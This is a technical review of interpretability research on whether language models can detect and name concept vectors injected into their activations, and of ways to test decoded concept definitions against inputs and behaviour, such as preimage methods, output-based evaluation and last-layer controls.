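Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, give the general form of this problem. An experimenter changes a model's internal state, and the model then reports the change correctly. The intervention may have produced the report by a path that does not run through the state:

- Introspection: intervention → internal state → report about the state
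- Causal bypassing: intervention → internal state, and separately intervention → report

In a hypothetical example, researchers train a model on texts that praise circles. The model starts choosing circles when asked to draw a shape, and it also says that it prefers them. The report is true, but the model may have learned to choose circles and to write "I like circles" separately. More training would strengthen both behaviors, so a report that changes with the intervention does not rule out bypassing.

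Morris and Plunkett think that asking a model to name an injected concept is highly susceptible to this problem. They first considered asking it to detect an injection much safer, but later added that this might not avoid the problem either. They call for an intervention that changes an internal state and could not plausibly produce an accurate report except through that state.

### Removing the injection before the question

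In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector was still active while the model answered, so it could directly affect the words of the reply. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct while it processed an opening exchange with a fixed reply, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The model could detect the injection only through the data that attention had stored from the opening exchange. It had not written the fixed reply under the influence of the vector, so odd wording could not reveal the injection.

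The researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the next word after "The answer is". When they only asked about an injected thought, the probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, it was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The ongoing effect of an active vector cannot explain this difference.

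Part of the difference may still arise because the injections make the model less certain in general. They barely changed its answers to plain factual questions. But for questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injected thoughts.

The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Accuracy was 68% to 84% when the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", and it was highest when they added meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

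For naming, the researchers used an answer that the vector does not directly promote. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. If "circle" were item 7, the circle vector could make "circle" more likely without making "7" more likely. They measured success by mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

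where X is the injected concept and Y the model's choice. The value is 0 bits if the choices are unrelated to the injections and log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if they are always correct. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, read with the logit lens near the end of the network. At that point the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

This is good evidence that information about the concept survives after the injection stops, but weaker evidence that the model notices the injection. The word "circle" would be on the list, so attention could match it with what remains of the vector without the model representing that a thought had been injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the injected representation may simply persist, and found the highest mutual information under a prompt where detection was no better than chance.

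### Reporting a position

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask the model where the injection was. They add a concept vector at one of ten labelled tokens in the prompt, or make no change, and the model has to answer with the token's label or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model cannot use its own earlier words as evidence.

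This design controls well for the confound. The circle vector is the same whether the researcher adds it at token 3 or token 6, but the correct answer is different. If the vector only promoted certain words, it would promote the same ones in both cases.

| Model | Correct position when injected | Correct "none" when not injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
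| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Random vectors of the same length scored below that, so the models were not just responding to the size of the disturbance. However, the researchers tested only concepts that had done well in a calibration round, so the figures overstate performance on concepts in general. LLaMA was also unreliable in some versions of the test. When shuffled digits were the labels, it correctly answered "none" on only 13.3% of trials without an injection.

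Zou and colleagues then looked for the responsible attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. In each model, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it reported. To test this, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one token with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the token from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of cases and the token from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%.

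The swap shows that the answer depends on information about where the injection was, which is much of what a test for bypassing requires. But the models may only be finding the token whose activation is unusual for its context. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found in 2026 that models that detect injections cannot reliably distinguish them from comparable changes to the input text. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can still count as introspection if the report is grounded, internal, and more than a direct translation of the change into an answer.

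### Detecting an anomaly without identifying it

Macar and colleagues used transcoders to trace how Gemma3-27B detects injections. Transcoders express an MLP's computation as a sum of a few features, much as a sparse autoencoder does for an activation. They found that many features, which they call evidence carriers, respond to injections in different directions. These features suppress a smaller set of "gate" features in later layers that normally promote the answer "no". An injected vector can therefore lead the model to answer "yes" by suppressing its default "no".

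When the researchers reset the gate features to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gate features' values from an injected run into a run without an injection, the model reported a thought in up to 25.1% of cases. Naming depended much less on the gates. When the researchers supplied the start of the reply, resetting the gates reduced naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

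Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on a single direction that favours "yes". If it did, adding and subtracting the same vector could not both lead to detection. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between the two concept vectors, adding it in one trial and subtracting it in another. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported a thought both times. A direction that favours "yes" may contribute to detection, but it cannot explain these cases.

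A model can detect an injection even when there is no concept to name. Lindsey injected random vectors with the length of a strong concept vector, and Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials. The words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Any report of an injection was correct in these trials, but the words were probably guesses. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept.

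Lederman and Mahowald also tested a simpler explanation for detection, which Macar and colleagues call probability matching. With the circle vector active, a model assigns a higher probability to text about circles. The conversation contains none, so its text is less probable than it would normally be, and the model may report that something is wrong for this reason alone. Lederman and Mahowald found that this could explain some of the detections but not all.

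Suppose a researcher injects the circle vector, and the model answers the question about injected thoughts with "Yes, it is about an apple." The model has correctly detected an injection but misidentified the concept. Even if it had answered "circle," the researcher would still need to make the usual comparison with random vectors and other concepts.

### Masked measurement on open models

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a negative result. Ferrara altered activations and attention heads in eight open-weight models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether their computation had changed. A model's answers had to beat three controls: sham runs with no alteration, random changes calibrated to disturb the output as much as the real one, and a second copy of the model given only the visible text.

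The comparison with sham runs matters because a model that always claims to notice something would otherwise look perfect. If H is the share of "yes" answers after a real change and F the share after a sham, the usual measure of discrimination is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that says "yes" in 40% of both kinds of run scores 0.

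Over 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs, Ferrara found an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. He calculated that any true advantage was below 0.15 percentage points. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that he had trained to report the changes identified all 100 real changes and all 100 shams in a separate set, so the test could have detected this ability.

Ferrara's results are strong evidence that the models did not report these changes in answer to these questions. They do not contradict the concept-injection results, because Ferrara zeroed activations, rescaled them, added noise or replaced them with reference values, and none of these operations adds a concept that the model might recognise. The models were also fairly small, at up to 15 billion parameters. Ordinary Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer on every trial he could score, so its AUROC was exactly 0.500. The identical answers may reflect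 a habitual response to the question.

### Seen or injected

A model that can process images allows a further test, because a concept can be in the picture, in the injected vector or in neither. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked six such models what they saw, whether someone had injected a thought, and what the thought was. If the picture shows a lamp and the researcher injects the vector for "circle", the correct answers are "lamp", "yes" and "circle".

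With a blank grey image, Gemma-3-27B detected and named the injected concept, without claiming to see it, in 34.7% of trials. It reported an injection in 3 of the 972 trials that had none. When the researchers kept the injection but asked for "the first single word that comes to your mind", the model wrote the exact concept word in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts. If the injected vector had only made the word more likely, the two rates should have been closer.

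That comparison is between two prompts, and small changes to the prompt had equally large effects. Success fell to zero when the model had to answer the question about an injection before the question about the image. Without the sentence explaining that an injected thought is separate from the image, success fell to 10.0%, and the model claimed to see the concept in 65% of trials. The steering-only prompt is therefore a useful control, but it does not give a fixed baseline.

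None of the other five models showed a clear ability to name concepts beyond such a baseline. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections with no false alarms, but it named the exact concept in only 3.3% of trials. When the researchers asked only for the first word that came to mind, it wrote the concept word 8.7% of the time.

Even Gemma-3-27B often assigned a concept to the wrong source:

| Condition | What Gemma-3-27B reported |
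|---|---|
| Injection with a grey image | claimed to see the concept in 22.7% of trials |
| The same at twice the strength | claimed to see it in 51% |
| Injection while the image showed another object | detected and correctly named the thought in 2.7%, down from 34.7% |
| No injection, with a reworded prompt and a picture of an object | claimed an injected thought for 93% of pictures |

In the last case, the "thoughts" were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. A strong injection could similarly make the model describe a circle in a blank image. The word "circle" would be a correct reading of the vector, but the claim that the circle is in the image would be false.

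The researchers also made vectors from pictures and injected them at the positions where the model processes the image. At layer 21, Gemma-3-27B claimed to see the concept in nearly half the trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. When the researchers injected strong random vectors at the same positions, the model reported an injection in up to 46% of trials but named no concept that they could check. A coherent concept may therefore be harder for the model to recognise as injected than random noise.

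### Why silence is weak evidence of absence

A model may fail to report a concept because it cannot put that internal state into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) studies this limit. The paper's tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the concepts that activations are "poised to verbalize" by measuring an activation's average causal effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*).

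Bownds summarises the conclusion as a division between a privileged set of representations, which the model can report and reason with deliberately, and a much larger amount of processing that stays inaccessible. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate the reportable part in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary is not fully independent, because they discussed the work with Lindsey, a co-author, while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work by comparing the model's workspace with the small part of human brain activity that people can describe. The point about silence does not depend on that comparison being right.

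If the division is correct, the circle vector might contain information about equal distance that helps the model with geometry but lies outside the reportable set. The model could then describe the vector as "a round shape" even though this information was present. But the lens averages over contexts, so the model might still be able to put a representation with a low value into words under a suitable prompt.

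A model sometimes fails to report a state that it could put into words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer of Qwen after an injection. The probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Without the extra document, Qwen's most likely answer to the direct question was still "no".

Training may contribute to this suppression. Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma3-27B uses to refuse requests, on the theory that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Separately, they trained a single vector and kept it active on every trial. On concepts not used in training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Because the vector is always the same, it carries no information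 about which concept the researchers injected, so most of that information must already have been available to the model.

The activations of Ferrara's models also contained information that was missing from their answers. In the two models he tested most closely, a linear probe on the activations detected whether he had made a change, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. Some of this information reached Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence, though not the yes-or-no answer that a person would normally read. The answer was always the same, but the stated confidence was lower after a real change, and this difference separated real changes from shams with an AUROC of 0.647.

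Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues recovered missing reports in one case but not in another. When Gemma-3-27B first had to say whether there was an injection, it never reported one. Adding a direction at layer 45 that favours "yes" raised correct detection and naming to 38.7%, so the concept had already been available. With a different introduction, the same direction produced more "yes" answers, but the model named the thought correctly in only 2.7% of trials, though it still claimed to see the concept in about half of all trials.

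Lindsey's results for Opus 4.1 give a sense of how little a denial establishes. Suppose a researcher injects the circle vector on half the trials and the model correctly reports it on 20% of those, with no false alarms. A trial without a correct report then lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

A correct report is much stronger evidence. It would raise the probability from 50% to about 87% even if the true false-alarm rate were 3%, which 100 trials without a false alarm cannot rule out.

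## Testing a decoded definition against inputs and behaviour

A decoded definition is a hypothesis about what a vector encodes. A researcher can test it against inputs and behaviour, without asking a model to describe the vector again. If the circle vector encodes "all points at the same distance from a centre", other texts that convey this property should produce similar activations, and injecting the vector should change the model's answers to questions that depend on the property.

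### Other inputs with nearly the same activation

A reconstruction score compares a vector with one description of it. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, compare it with the activations that other texts produce. Suppose the studied model has almost the same activation for "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog", but a clearly different one whenever the subject is someone else. The activation then encodes the subject and little else. For an activation z, they define a set of inputs called the ε-preimage:

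$$B_\varepsilon(z) = \{x : D(f(x), z) \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here f(x) is the model's activation for the text x, D measures the distance between two activations, and ε is a threshold the researcher chooses. The activation encodes the properties that all the texts in the set share and leaves out those that vary freely among them.

There are too many possible texts to check them all, so Huang and colleagues train a small decoder to generate texts from the activation. They then run each text through the studied model and measure how far its activation is from z. This removes the decoder's mistakes, because a text with a different activation falls outside the set, but it cannot reveal texts that the decoder never generates. If the decoder generated no sentences about wheels, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the circle vector excludes wheels. Huang and colleagues looked for such gaps in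 one case study by enumerating inputs. They also wrote counterexamples to their hypotheses, and these always fell outside the set.

Huang and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given "vzzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it has to output 7, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. For an input with three occurrences of the target letter "g", the texts with nearby activations before the first layer's MLP all had "g" as their target, but some contained four of them. After the MLP, only texts with three remained within the distance threshold. In the next layer, at the colon, texts with three of some other target letter were also close, so the activation there encoded the count but little about which letter was counted. Huang and colleagues confirmed this path by replacing the activations along it with those from an input that differed in one letter. The replacement accounted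 for the whole change in the prediction.

The result depends on the threshold ε. Huang and colleagues used 0.1 in this example, with distance measured as a fraction of the activation's length, and say they varied ε until the set showed coherent concepts. A very small ε leaves only near-copies of the source text, so the activation seems to encode every detail, while a large ε makes it seem to encode only a broad topic. Researchers testing a definition should therefore report results at several thresholds or fix one in advance.

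Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, extend the method to models with up to 8 billion parameters. They can replace the sharp threshold with weights that fall gradually with distance:

$$P(x; z) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{d(z(x), z)^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

In their illustration, the source text is "John is a doctor." The sentence "Mary is a doctor" gets a high weight and "John hates apples" a low one, which suggests that the activation encodes the subject's occupation. To test such a hypothesis, a researcher writes a function φ that labels each text, for example with an occupation, and calculates the feature consistency rate:

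$$\mathrm{FCR}(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x, \hat z)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x;\hat z)}\,\mathbf{1}[\varphi(x) = \varphi(\hat x)]$$

This is the share of sampled texts that have the same label as the source text $\hat x$, averaged over many source texts and their activations $\hat z$.

The consistency rate needs a baseline because Luo and colleagues sample only from texts for a particular task, such as translation prompts. If 90% of the texts in a collection mentioned something round, two texts chosen at random would have the same label 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A consistency rate of 82% for "round" would be no evidence that the activations encode roundness.

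### Ellipses, wheels and circles of friends

For the circle vector, a researcher can choose comparison texts that separate the possible meanings. "A circle of friends" uses the word "circle" without meaning the shape, but the text has to mention the friends before "circle", because the activation at that word cannot reflect later words. The distances in the table are invented, and all activations come from the last word of each text.

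| Text | Word "circle" | Curved shape | Equal distance from a centre | Distance from the circle vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On the sand she drew a circle" | yes | yes | yes | 0.08 |
| "Among her friends she trusted a small circle" | yes | no | no | 0.19 |
| "On the board she drew a wheel" | no | yes | yes, for the rim | 0.27 |
| "On the board she drew an ellipse" | no | yes | no | 0.28 |
| "On the board she drew a square" | no | no | no | 0.36 |

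These distances would suggest that the word matters most and that curved shapes are closer than straight-sided ones. They give almost no support to the decoded definition, since the wheel is hardly closer than the ellipse. But "wheel" is also associated with vehicles and spokes, which could hide a real effect of the equal-distance definition. A cleaner comparison would use the same last word in two texts that define it differently, as in the made-up-word test.

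Distance can also miss information that takes up a small part of the vector. Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, studied how the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents objects in short videos. At one layer, directions for an object's colour accounted for 11.86% of the activations' total squared length, while directions for its position in space accounted for only 0.085%. Two objects of the same colour could therefore have activations that are very close together even if the model represented their positions differently. If equal distance is a similarly small component of the circle vector, later layers might use it even though the input test doesn't detect it.

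### Input-based and output-based evaluation

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared tests on inputs with tests on outputs. They evaluated descriptions of SAE features and single neurons in four models, including GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B.

For the input-based evaluation, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral sentences that should not. The researchers recorded the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and a description passed if the average was higher for the first five than for the neutral five. This is a lenient test, since any margin is enough and the neutral sentences can be about anything. For a feature that encodes circles, "shapes" might pass as easily as a precise definition. To test whether the feature encodes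 equal distance from a centre, the neutral sentences would have to be about ellipses and ovals.

In the output-based evaluation, the researchers held the feature at a high value while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". Three prompts at four strengths gave 12 texts. The researchers made two more sets of texts by amplifying two random features, then asked GPT-4o mini to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. They set each strength by how far the injection shifted the next-token probabilities, so that strengths were comparable between features.

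Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual feature descriptions, based on activating texts, with descriptions based on the tokens a feature promotes. They found these tokens either by applying the logit lens to the feature's vector or by amplifying the feature and recording which token scores changed most. Descriptions from activating texts did better on the input-based evaluation, and descriptions from tokens did better on the output-based one, often by margins of up to 15% to 30%. Combining all three sources generally gave the best results on both evaluations. For Gemma-2, such combinations improved on the best single method by 6% to 10%.

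Each kind of description did best when tested on the side, input or output, that the researchers had used to make it. This is partly to be expected, but it shows that success on one side does not guarantee success on the other. For example, one feature responded to text about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues interpret the feature as promoting war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who had seen only the activating texts would not have predicted this effect, while the effect alone might have suggested that the feature responded to text about military history.

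Output descriptions can still lead to correct predictions about inputs. The researchers used them to find texts that activate some "dead" features in Gemma-2, for which no activating text was previously known. This is a demanding test because the descriptions were based on the features' effects on output but were checked against inputs.

Like a description based on outputs, a decoded definition comes from an injection. If the circle vector pushes the model towards geometry in an inspection prompt, it may do so in an output test through the same mechanism. An input test is therefore a more independent check. The researcher can make the choice in an output test harder by replacing the random features with the vectors for "ellipse", "sphere" and "wheel".

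### Putting the definition in place of the vector

If a definition captures what a vector does, using it as an instruction in a prompt should also have the same effect as the vector. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) use this test in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* to check models' definitions of newly invented words. They add a token to the vocabulary and train its embedding on examples of a concept, such as flattery, wrong answers or short texts. They freeze the rest of the model, so everything the new word conveys has to be in that one vector.

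They then ask the model what the word means and put its definition into a prompt without the word. They call this plug-in evaluation. It gives the researcher a standard for comparison, because the training examples fix the behaviour that the word should produce. A simple way to express the result is the share of the word's effect that the definition recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{B_{\text{definition}} - B_0}{B_{\text{word}} - B_0}$$

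where B is how often the behaviour occurs and $B_0$ is the rate with neither the word nor the definition. In an invented example, the model gives one-sentence answers 10% of the time by default, 90% with the new word and 70% with its definition. The definition recovers 60 of 80 points, or 75%.

Passing the plug-in test shows that the definition is useful, but the text and the vector may still produce the behaviour in different ways. Hewitt and colleagues found "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to the concept when a human reads them but lead the model to behave similarly. Such a word would pass the test without telling the reader what the vector means. A correct definition could also fail if the model is poor at following it as an instruction.

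No one has trained a target behaviour for the circle vector, so the researcher would compare answers to many questions. One prompt would contain the injected vector and another the typed words "the set of all points at the same distance from a centre". Asked "How much water does it hold?", the model might answer "none, it is flat" with the vector and give a formula for a sphere's volume with the typed words. This would show that the definition lacks the phrase "in a plane", which the researcher could easily miss because the definition reads fluently. A third prompt with the typed word "circle" would again serve as a comparison.

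### Injecting just before the output

As in the introspection tests, a vector may change answers only by making certain words more likely. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *AlgoTrace*, using vectors meant to represent steps in solving a problem. Their main task was the travelling salesperson problem, in which a model must find the shortest round trip through several cities. A common shortcut is to always go to the nearest unvisited city.

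The researchers grouped Phi-4's activations into clusters, labelled the clusters from the surrounding text, and built a vector for each by averaging the outputs of 35 attention heads. Injecting the "nearest neighbour" vector raised the share of routes that followed the nearest-neighbour shortcut by 56.1% over its baseline. As a control, they injected the same vector after the last layer, just before the unembedding matrix. As with the logit lens, no later layer can process the vector there, so it can only raise or lower the scores of particular words. They subtracted the control's largest effect over a wide range of strengths from the effect of the ordinary injection, which left an increase of 33.2% for the nearest-neighbour vector.

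They also tried to rebuild each vector from the 100 tokens it promoted most. The table compares results for the vector most closely connected to each outcome. All figures are changes from the baseline, and negative values mean the step came earlier in the text.

| Outcome | Original effect | After subtracting the last-layer control | Vector rebuilt from 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nearest-neighbour routes | +56.1% | +33.2% | +21.1% |
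| Number of different routes | +143.9% | +73.9% | +62.0% |
| First distance calculation | −86.5% | −44.8% | −71.9% |
| Final answer | −81.5% | −63.5% | −16.2% |
| Verification words | +706.5% | +516.3% | +71.7% |
| Comparison words | +1,103.7% | +1,059.8% | +2,458.5% |

Boosting words could account for about two fifths of the nearest-neighbour effect and almost half of the effects on the number of routes and the first distance calculation. The remainder is good evidence that later layers did something with the vectors. But these are the best results over several layers and strengths. At layer 17 and strength 1.25, which the researchers found worked well in general, the nearest-neighbour vector raised the share of nearest-neighbour routes by only 0.7%. They report that this vector works better in slightly earlier layers. The vectors' effects also overlapped. After the subtraction, the nearest-neighbour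 vector brought the first distance calculation forward by 42.2%, almost as much as the vector for calculating distances did.

The two controls give conflicting results for comparison words. The last-layer injection explained little of the effect, but the vector rebuilt from 100 tokens had more than twice the original effect. A likely reason is that a vector containing only information about words can still have an effect when later layers process it, which the last-layer control doesn't test.

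The same limitation applies to the circle vector. If injecting it leads to "equal" in the prompt "She measured from the middle of the X to its edge in two directions, and the lengths were", the researcher can repeat the injection just before the output. If the later injection does not produce "equal", that would show that the vector does not simply promote that word. But the vector might still convey only the word "circle", from which the later layers work out the answer.

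### Directions that a probe cannot read

Wang and Gao used a different control, a vector of the same length that a probe cannot detect. They fitted a linear probe W at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict an object's three coordinates from its activation. They then calculated the direction v that should move the predicted x-coordinate and leave the other two unchanged. To make the control, they started with a random vector g and removed everything that the probe could read:

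$$v_\perp = (I - W^{+}W)\,g, \qquad W v_\perp = 0$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of W, and they rescaled the result to the length of v. They added each vector to an object's activations in both the positive and the negative direction.

With v, the predicted coordinate moved in the expected direction in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 for the control. At the largest positive strength, 0.30, the average shift was 0.0908 with v and 0.001 with the control, a ratio of about 82. The ratio is large mainly because the control's shift happened to be close to zero. At −0.30, the ratio was 4.9.

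Wang and Gao regard this as strong evidence that the model uses the direction. However, they measured the probe's prediction, not the model's answers. They had chosen v because it moves that prediction and the control because it doesn't, so much of the result followed from those choices. To show that the model uses the direction, they would have to find that v changes the model's answers about where objects are and that the control does not.

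The control is also close to an ordinary random vector, because the probe reads only three directions out of several thousand. For the circle vector, a harder control would be a direction that a probe for equal distance cannot read but that encodes some other real feature, such as the surface she drew on. The researcher would inject both vectors and compare the answers to the question about measured lengths.

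### Auxiliary lines that models describe but do not draw

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a case in which an injected vector affected descriptions but not problem-solving. They made the vector from geometry problems that require auxiliary lines, which are lines a solver adds to the figure, such as the height of a triangle. Each problem had an original picture and a solution picture with the lines already drawn. They subtracted the activations for the original pictures from those for the solution pictures and averaged the differences. For their concept vectors in general, they used 100 pairs and an injection strength of 1.

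Injecting the vector raised the scores of words for geometric relations, such as "parallel" and "perpendicular", while the scores of words for actions, such as "connect" and "extend", tended to fall. The researchers then had three models solve geometry problems with the vector injected. No model explicitly constructed an auxiliary line more than 15.3% of the time. The best-performing model, Gemma3-27B, improved its accuracy by only 1.6%, and no model improved by a statistically significant amount. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models treat auxiliary lines as static features of a picture rather than as steps towards a solution.

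The 15.3% is the highest rate at which models constructed lines, not an increase caused by the injection. The word scores also need care. Deng and colleagues measured

$$\text{boost} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{injected}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{normal}}}}$$

where ℓ is a word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. If an injection raised the scores of all words equally, this ratio would grow although no word became more probable. The contrast between relation words and action words is therefore better evidence than the size of either change.

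It is also uncertain how well the vector reproduces the effect of real auxiliary lines. For other concepts, the researchers compared the change in a word's score after an injection with the change after showing the picture. The ratio, where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.78 and 0.98 for objects, styles, emotions and abstract concepts. They did not list a value for auxiliary lines. It would help to know whether the models solve more problems when they see the solution pictures themselves. If they don't, the vector's failure is weak evidence about what it encodes.

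The way the researchers made the vector suggests two other explanations. Averaging over many problems may preserve the information that a figure contains extra lines but lose which points those lines should connect, which a solver needs to know. The solution pictures also show the lines already drawn. If the model represents the lines as present, it would be more likely to describe them than to write "connect" or "extend", which could explain why the scores for these words fell.

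### Why describing and using can come apart

A model only has to turn the injected signal into suitable words to describe a concept, but to use it, the model must also recognise that the problem calls for the concept, combine it with the problem's details and carry out further steps. The injection may come too late for the layers that normally perform these extra steps, or at a token from which they don't retrieve information. For example, a model injected with the circle vector might define a circle correctly but fail to use equal distance when asked where a treasure five metres from an oak could be.

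A model may not name a concept even when an injection raises the matching word's score. When Deng and colleagues injected object vectors while the model viewed a blank white picture, the scores of the matching words rose more than with real scenes, but the models seldom wrote those words. When they subtracted an object's vector while the object was in the picture, the models mentioned the object much less often, yet the word's score rose by a factor of a million or more in the deeper layers. They suggest the models were compensating for the missing information, but did not test this directly. Researchers should therefore specify before an output test whether they will measure word scores, written answers or completed tasks.

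A vector can also influence a procedure that its active tokens do not describe. In the work by Lippl and colleagues, one cluster was active mostly on the final distance of a route, so a label based on those tokens might have been "total distance". But the researchers noticed that checks often followed these tokens, and injecting the cluster's vector increased verification and comparison.

An output test provides stronger evidence when it succeeds than when it fails. If the circle vector changes a range of answers as its definition predicts, and suitable controls do not, the definition has substantial support. If nothing changes, the definition may be wrong, or the model may be unable to use the information in that setting.

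### Whether a vector has one true meaning

Gur-Arieh and colleagues hold that a feature's causal role determines the concept it represents. That role is how inputs activate the feature and how the feature changes the outputs. On this view, a label attached to the vector itself could not determine what the vector means.

An activation's numbers have meaning only in relation to the weights that produce and process them. Suppose someone rotates every activation in the residual stream by the same matrix R, so that h becomes Rh, and adjusts the model's weights to undo the rotation wherever a layer reads the stream and to apply it wherever a layer adds to it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the new model gives exactly the same outputs as the old one, but its circle vector is a different list of numbers. Injecting the old circle vector into the new model might produce nonsense.

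Researchers know the right answer in advance when they use planted facts or small artificial models, but these cases do not require an activation to have a meaning beyond its causal role. In the letter-counting model, for instance, an activation can be correctly described as encoding "three". Huang and colleagues established this by showing which inputs produced similar activations and how replacing those activations changed the prediction. Such cases show how to find a causal role when the task is simple enough.

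A more serious difficulty is that a causal role rarely fits into one sentence. It covers every input and every context, and the input side and the behaviour side can differ, as with the feature for business competition and war. A vector injected at an unusual strength or layer may also have effects that it never has in an ordinary run, and it is unclear whether these belong to its role. For a copied activation, the most relevant evidence is what the model did with it while processing the source prompt.

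"All points at the same distance from a centre" and "a group of friends" lead to different predictions about inputs and answers, so tests can reject one of these descriptions. To test whether the circle vector encodes the defining property or only the word, a researcher could try to remove a direction for equal distance from the activation while leaving the word "circle" recoverable. If the model then still named the shape but made more mistakes about measured lengths, and removing other directions of similar size did not have this effect, the property would have a role of its own. If no intervention could separate the two, "the word circle" and "the definition of a circle" might be two descriptions of the same role in that model.
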